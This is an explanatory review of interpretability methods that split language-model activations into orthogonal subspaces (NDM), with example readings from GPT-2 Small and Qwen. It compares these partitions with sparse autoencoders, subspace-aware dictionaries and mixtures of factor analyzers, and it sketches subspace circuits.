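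Huang and Hahn report that the uninterpreted subspaces tend to be quite independent of the others, which makes them among the most successful parts of the partition by NDM's own criterion. Independence evidently does not guarantee that a person can interpret a subspace. Huang and Hahn also consider that R might need more training, that meaningful subspaces might not be exactly orthogonal, and that some of the model's variables might be too abstract to recognize from inputs.

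### Retrieved and transported knowledge in Qwen

Huang and Hahn examined the two subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B that mattered most for recalling a prizewinner's field in the knowledge-conflict experiment. They built a new database from 2,000 MiniPile texts and 250 prompts. Each prompt contained true statements about two Nobel prizewinners.

The 256-dimensional subspace with the strongest effect encodes information about the current name. At a first name, the preimage shows only that the token is part of a person's name. Once there are enough tokens to identify the person, which can happen before the full name is complete, it shows information the model has stored about them, for example that they are an economist.

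The subspace with the second-strongest effect contains knowledge from earlier in the text. At the first name "Kenneth", which does not yet identify anyone, it still held "Literature", the field of the previous prizewinner. It held the same kind of information at ordinary tokens such as "Prize", "Nobel" and the full stop. In another preimage, the shared content was "Economics".

From this, Huang and Hahn hypothesize that MLPs retrieve knowledge about a name and write it to a subspace like the first one, and that attention heads then copy it to a subspace like the second one at later tokens. They think this probably happens repeatedly across the middle layers, but they have not tested the hypothesis.

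The readings make it more likely that the first subspace affects recall because it contains the recalled fact. But Huang and Hahn had to lower the threshold to 0.7 for this subspace, and they think it also encodes other things. For the second subspace, some preimages had no clear interpretation, perhaps because the model had only partly identified a name. The prompts are all about Nobel prizes, so it may be hard to tell whether a subspace encodes that someone is an economist or that they won the economics prize. Huang and Hahn do not report readings for Qwen's other subspaces or for any in Gemma-2-2B.

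### How reliable the readings are

Huang and Hahn assigned the labels themselves after looking at the retrieved inputs. They say that the preimages are interpretable most of the time, but they do not give a count or report a blind test. In such a test, for example, someone who knows only the label "previous token" could try to predict which new inputs will be close to a query. A language model could also do the scoring, since *InversionView* describes its output as suitable in principle for automated interpretation and includes a proof of concept. It presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and the labels here are hypotheses in that sense. For GPT-2 Small, readers can browse more examples in a web application.

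There is also no comparison with readings from a random partition. Projecting onto a random subspace of moderate size roughly preserves the angles between vectors, so a random 96-dimensional subspace would give preimages similar to those of the whole activation. If the current token strongly affects the whole activation, a random subspace might well look like "local context" too. The label is therefore weak evidence that NDM found anything special. A subspace that depends on the previous token and hardly at all on the current one is much harder to explain this way, as is one that depends only on position.

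The position and topic subspaces are also informative because the five patching tests used in choosing the settings measure neither a token's position in a long text nor the text's topic.

The lowered thresholds make some interpretations less certain. At a similarity of 0.85, 72% of a retrieved block's squared length lies along the query's direction. At 0.7, this falls to 49%, so about half can encode something else. However, the same threshold is stricter in a larger subspace, because the similarity between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. This is 0.18 for 32 dimensions but 0.06 for the 256 dimensions of Qwen's subspace, where a similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance.

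The search can find only inputs that are in the database. If all the retrieved inputs share a property, the subspace may encode that property, or the few matching texts may happen to be alike. A decoder could generate new inputs that distinguish these two cases, but it would have to be trained first.

### One subspace, one variable?

Position comes closest to this ideal. It has its own 32-dimensional subspace after both layer 4 and layer 9, although Huang and Hahn trained the matrices for the two layers separately. Topic also has its own subspace at both layers, with 32 dimensions after layer 4 and 64 after layer 9.

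After layer 4, three subspaces, including the one for the previous token, each have a distinct interpretation that stays the same across the inputs shown. Together they make up a sixth of the space. After layer 9, the subspaces for induction output, topic, syntactic role and position make up 29% of the space, if we accept the looser description of syntactic role. Most of the rest encodes local context or has no clear interpretation.

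Even a subspace with a clear label can hold two values at once, such as "copyrighted" and "work", or "activities" and "performance". This differs from the mutually exclusive feature groups that motivate NDM. One could treat each pair as a single value of a broader variable, such as "recent words", but then the label "previous token" would be too narrow.

Some variables are also spread over several subspaces. Information about the current token appears in at least five subspaces after layer 4, and also in the repetition subspace when there is no repeat. In the patching experiments, the effect of the repeated name was likewise spread over several subspaces after layer 8. To remove or replace such a variable completely, a researcher would have to change several subspaces, along with whatever else they contain.

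## How a partition differs from an overcomplete dictionary

Most researchers who decompose activations without labels use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than a partition. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more entries than the activation has dimensions (*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). For example, an SAE that Shafran and colleagues used as a baseline has about 65,000 entries, while the Gemma-2-2B activations it decomposes have 2,304 dimensions.

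### Encoder, decoder and loss

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, they are

f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns the activation h into a list f, with one number for each dictionary entry. ReLU sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction, which is a column of D, and adds up the results. The vectors b and c are constants. Researchers usually call the dictionary entries "features", although they may not match the features that the model uses.

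Training minimizes

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m)

with every column of D fixed at length 1. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the active entries. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries instead.

The penalty causes an error even if the dictionary is perfect. If h is three times as long as one dictionary direction and λ is 0.5, the loss is smallest at a strength of 2.5, so the reconstruction is too short.

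### Two variables with 50 values each

Suppose an activation encodes the previous token and the topic, which are independent and have 50 possible values each, giving 2,500 combinations. An SAE can describe all of them with 100 directions, one for each value, with two active at a time. A partition can describe them with two subspaces of 50 clusters each, where every activation belongs to one cluster in each subspace.

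The SAE does not show that its 100 directions form two sets of 50, one for each variable. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of directions, 2,450 combine two values of the same variable, which never happens. The partition, by contrast, separates the variables but does not list their values, so a person has to find the clusters another way, for example by searching for preimages.

| | Orthogonal partition | Sparse autoencoder |
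|---|---|---|
| Number of units | At most one per dimension | More than the number of dimensions |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Approximate |
| Active on one input | Every subspace | A few directions |
| What one unit represents, ideally | A variable | One value of a variable |
| Effect of patching one unit | Changes the variable's value | Adds or removes one value |

Even a random rotation reconstructs every activation exactly, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that a partition is correct. In GPT-2 Small, the rotation turns 768 numbers into 768 other numbers. An SAE has to describe the activation with far fewer numbers, so its reconstruction error measures how well a short description works. Because a partition has no such error to measure, it needs other tests, such as patching.

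Interpreting a partition can also take less reading than interpreting an SAE. Huang and Hahn expect a single SAE feature to be about as easy to interpret as a single preimage. But if a subspace always encodes the same kind of information, reading a few preimages gives a good idea of the rest. With an SAE, someone has to inspect the features for the 50 tokens and 50 topics one by one, then work out which ones belong together.

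### Why swapping one SAE feature does not change a variable

Huang and Hahn did not run their patching tests on individual SAE features, because the result would mean something different. Suppose the previous token is "John" in the clean input and "Mary" in the corrupted one, and the SAE has a feature for each. There are two ways to patch a single feature:

- Copying the "Mary" feature from the corrupted input turns it on, but the "John" feature stays on too. The activation now records that the previous token is both John and Mary.
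- Copying the "John" feature turns it off, but nothing replaces it. The activation no longer records a previous token.

Patching both features would work, but the researcher would need to know that they are alternative values of one variable. A variable with 50 values has 1,225 pairs, and each requires patching a different pair of features. In a partition, patching the same subspace works for every pair.

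A feature for "John" also makes no difference in prompts without that name, so its average effect over prompts with varied names would be small. And testing every feature separately would take too much computation.

A single value is sometimes a more useful unit than a subspace. For example, to make a model write more about law, a researcher needs the direction for law, and knowing which subspace represents the topic does not provide that direction.

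### An SAE inside each subspace

The two approaches can be combined. Huang and Hahn suggest, as a thought experiment, training a separate SAE within each subspace, with only one feature active at a time. They expect its features to be the cluster centers, so interpreting a feature would be much like reading a preimage.

In the ideal example, each of the two SAEs would learn 50 features. Real subspaces may hold more than one value at a time. In GPT-2 Small, the previous-token subspace held both "copyrighted" and "work" at one position, so an SAE limited to one active feature would need a separate feature for that combination. Allowing two active features would avoid this, but it would also drop the assumption that the subspace holds one value at a time.

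### Building subspaces from SAE features

It is also possible to start from an SAE and group its features into subspaces. Engels and colleagues had clustered SAE features to find multidimensional ones, such as the days of the week. Huang and Hahn adapted their method to build the SAE-derived partition in their patching tests:

1. Cluster the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Sort the clusters, either by the average similarity within each cluster or by the number of features.
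3. For the next cluster, reconstruct activations using only its features, and discard reconstructions that are zero.
4. Remove the parts of these reconstructions that lie in subspaces already built.
5. Find the main directions of what remains, and keep those whose singular value (a measure of their size) is above a chosen fraction of the largest one. These directions form a new subspace.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the subspaces fill the whole space or no clusters remain. In the second case, add the leftover directions to complete the matrix.

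Huang and Hahn tried two ways to form the clusters. One connected each direction to its most similar neighbors. None of the 16 settings they kept for this version gave a usable partition, mainly because it produced a few big clusters and many tiny ones. The other, spectral clustering, takes the number of clusters as a setting. It gave 13 usable partitions, whose average Gini coefficients on the five GPT-2 Small patching tests ranged from 0.31 to 0.56:

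| Clusters | Sorted by | Cutoff 0.01 | Cutoff 0.03 | Cutoff 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Similarity | – | – | 0.56 |
| 10 | Size | – | – | 0.49 |
| 25 | Similarity | – | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 25 | Size | – | – | 0.50 |
| 50 | Similarity | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 50 | Size | – | – | 0.48 |
| 100 | Similarity | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100 | Size | – | – | 0.56 |

The cutoff in step 5 matters most. Raising it improved the score in every possible comparison. With a low cutoff, the first clusters probably take up many minor directions, which leaves too little space for the later ones. Even the lowest score is higher than a random rotation's, so SAE features contain some information about which directions belong together. NDM's best partition still scored higher.

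Cosine similarity is not an ideal way to find feature groups. In the earlier game example, rock and paper have a cosine of −1/2, while rock and heads have a cosine of 0. Clustering by similarity would therefore group rock with heads before grouping it with paper, even though rock and paper are alternatives to each other.

One could instead look for features that are never active together, but this takes a lot of data. If two unrelated features are each active on one token in 1,000, they coincide on only about one token in a million, so a pair that never coincides in a million tokens could still be unrelated.

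### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Some recent dictionaries use subspaces as their entries from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that an activation has the form

h = V₁z₁ + … + V_F z_F + noise

Each V is a set of orthogonal directions that span one feature's subspace, and z gives the position within it. As in the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, most features are inactive on any given input (their z is zero), and the subspaces are only nearly orthogonal. If μ is the largest dot product between unit vectors from two different subspaces, a result about recovering the blocks requires fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active features. With μ = 0.1, at most five can be active.

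Dalili and Mahdavi argue that an ordinary SAE breaks multidimensional features into many pieces. Suppose the months form a circle in a plane, and directions can have negative strengths, as this analysis allows. If the SAE can use two directions at once, two are enough to reach every point on the circle. If it can use only one at a time, it needs 16 evenly spaced directions to keep the error below 10% of the radius, and 158 to keep it below 1%.

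They prove a general version of this. To represent a d-dimensional feature using at most k < d directions at a time, the number of directions must be at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation, ε is the largest allowed error, and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For d = 5 and k = 1, halving the error makes this minimum 16 times as large. The result assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small region of directions in its subspace. A variable with only a few separate values does not meet this condition.

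The penalty in the loss also encourages extra directions, even when the SAE already has enough to reconstruct every activation. Take h = (3, 3) and λ = 0.5. With one dictionary direction along each axis, the best strengths are 2.5 and 2.5:

½(0.5² + 0.5²) + 0.5 × 5 = 2.75

Adding a direction along the diagonal lets the SAE use a single strength of about 3.74:

½ × 0.5² + 0.5 × 3.74 ≈ 2.00

Adding the new direction lowers the loss even though the first two could already express everything it can. Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for activations spread evenly over a sphere in the feature's subspace, provided λ is not too large. The proof does not cover SAEs that keep only the k largest entries.

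Their alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), makes each dictionary entry a group of several directions and allows only a fixed number of groups to be active at once. A penalty on the sum of singular values lets the groups have different numbers of dimensions.

In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features and eight SASA groups that responded to the names of months. Twelve of the SAE features accounted for 28% of the activation strength in their set, while two of the SASA groups accounted for 67% in theirs. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they are based on different measures and different numbers of units. More informatively, the average positions of the 12 months within the main SASA group formed a complete ring in calendar order.

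On GPT-2, SASA had less absorption than SAEs with a matched budget. Absorption happens when a feature that should respond to a whole class misses some members because more specific features respond to them instead. A small number of SASA's coordinates also predicted membership in a concept family more accurately, but SASA reconstructed activations less well.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to images. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper on block-sparse dictionaries for visual concepts.

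### Can a model have more variables than fit at right angles?

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d orthogonal subspaces. NDM's minimum size of 32 dimensions lowers this limit to 24 in GPT-2 Small. If the model stores more independent variables than fit, some must overlap, and no orthogonal partition can separate them. A dictionary of subspaces does not have this limit.

In the toy network with four feature groups in ten dimensions, for example, no rotation could put the two overlapping groups in separate subspaces. Huang and Hahn did not run NDM on this network.

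A model could make room for more variables by storing them in nearly orthogonal subspaces, but this is harder when the variables need many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, but two random 32-dimensional subspaces typically contain directions, one in each, with a cosine of about 0.4.

One possible reply to the objection is that there could be far fewer variables than features, since 24 variables with 1,000 values each would account for 24,000 features. Another is that variables the model never uses at the same time can share a subspace, as mutually exclusive features can. The subspace in GPT-2 Small that encodes either repetition or the current token might be an example. The limit would then apply only to variables that are active together. But the meaning of a shared subspace depends on the input, so one label per subspace would no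 longer be enough.

A partition could also be correct but coarse. If two variables overlap with each other but not with anything else, one block can hold both. A researcher could still patch this block without disturbing other blocks, and use an SAE to separate the variables inside it.

Whether these replies are enough depends on how many variables a model uses at once. SAEs can give a rough estimate. Suppose an SAE needed 40 features for a typical activation after layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. With NDM's 11 subspaces, that would be almost four active features per subspace, whereas a feature group allows only one. This would suggest that each subspace holds several variables. But if Dalili and Mahdavi are right that SAEs split multidimensional features, some of the 40 could be pieces of the same feature, and the number of variables could be much lower.

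### Different subspaces in different regions

Shafran and colleagues avoid the limit in another way, by using different subspaces in different parts of the activation space. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), describes the activations in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the region's center, the columns of W_k are its directions of local variation, and z gives the position along them. Training adjusts the centers, directions, noise level and region frequencies to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

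Twelve mixtures were trained on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 million activations for each mixture. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each region has a center and ten directions, so the largest mixtures contain about 352,000 vectors and are also overcomplete dictionaries. However, a mixture describes an activation mostly with the vectors of one region.

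Like an SAE, an MFA can divide one concept among several units, although the positions of the MFA's regions show which ones are close together. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbors, using a language model to judge whether they had the same theme. At least one neighbor matched in 61% of cases, and all three in 20%. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a larger neighborhood for emotions.

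In one test, the parts of an activation that judges considered interpretable made up 96% of the total length for MFAs and 29% for SAEs. The comparison is limited because an MFA divides each activation into only two parts, a center and an offset, while an SAE can use many features. The judging procedures also differed. For SAEs, a language model checked whether existing feature descriptions matched the context, so a poor description could make a good feature look uninterpretable.

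Shafran and colleagues also used two benchmarks that test whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given variable. The RAVEL tasks concern a place's country, continent and language, and MCQA concerns the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question. The scores are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
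| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFAs beat SAEs on all eight tasks and came close to DAS, which learns from labeled variables, on several. For the benchmarks, Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large mixtures. They then used labels to learn which parts to intervene on. The SAEs also used labels for that step, but they are described as large-scale, so part of the MFAs' advantage may come from fitting the task data.

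On Gemma-2-2B, using only the regions' centers left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged but lowered the MCQA score from about 80% to 39%. The center is therefore enough to represent a place's continent, but the position of the answer depends on variation within regions.

The large mixtures did well in steering, where activations are changed so that the model writes about a chosen concept. Moving an activation towards a region's center achieved a median score about twice that of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and about a third higher overall in Llama-3.1-8B, despite a weak result at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any method trained without labels.

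MFAs reconstructed activations better than SAEs in some settings and worse in others. At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean squared error was 0.80 for the largest mixture, which had 32,000 regions, and 0.59 for the SAE. At layer 18, the largest mixture did slightly better than the SAE (4.48 against 4.60), and at layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, mixtures of every size did much better. These last two results, from Shafran and colleagues' own figures, contradict their statement that SAEs have lower error in all settings.

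Shafran and colleagues cite NDM but did not include it as a baseline, so their results do not show whether local regions work better than a global partition. RAVEL's place attributes would be a difficult test for NDM anyway, because NDM might merge country and continent. Huang and Hahn avoided those attributes for that reason.

### Tracing connections between subspaces

Huang and Hahn suggest using a partition to build "subspace circuits". Circuits made from SAE features usually describe one input at a time, because different texts activate different features. A partition and the model's weights are the same for every input, so the connections between subspaces could describe the model's computation in general. The goal would be an explanation similar to source code, in which each subspace acts as a variable.

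The basic calculation is simple. Let R_s be the rows of R for subspace s, and ĥ_s the activation's block in it. An attention head multiplies the activation by a key matrix W_K, which helps determine how much attention the token receives. Since the activation is the sum of its components in all the subspaces, the result is also a sum:

W_K h = Σₛ (W_K R_sᵀ) ĥ_s

If W_K R_sᵀ is near zero, the head's keys barely depend on subspace s. The same calculation works for the query and value matrices. The product R_s W_O, where W_O is the head's output matrix, shows how strongly the head writes to subspace s.

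A first test could use GPT-2 Small. In the IOI circuit, head 11 in layer 4 copies the previous token, and induction heads in layer 5 use this information in their keys. The previous-token subspace after layer 4 has 64 of the 768 dimensions, so if the copying head wrote equally in all directions, about 8% of its squared output weights would fall in this subspace. A much larger share, together with large key weights in the layer 5 heads, would connect the copying head, the subspace and the induction heads without running the model on any text. Huang and Hahn do not report this test, although they have released the matrix it needs.

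A full circuit would be harder to build. NDM learns a separate partition at each site, so researchers would have to match the subspaces of different layers. Large weights also don't guarantee a large effect, because activations may vary little in the directions that a head reads. The nonlinear function in an MLP can combine information from several subspaces, so a matrix product alone doesn't describe what the layer computes. Huang and Hahn say the current partitions may not be good enough for this plan.
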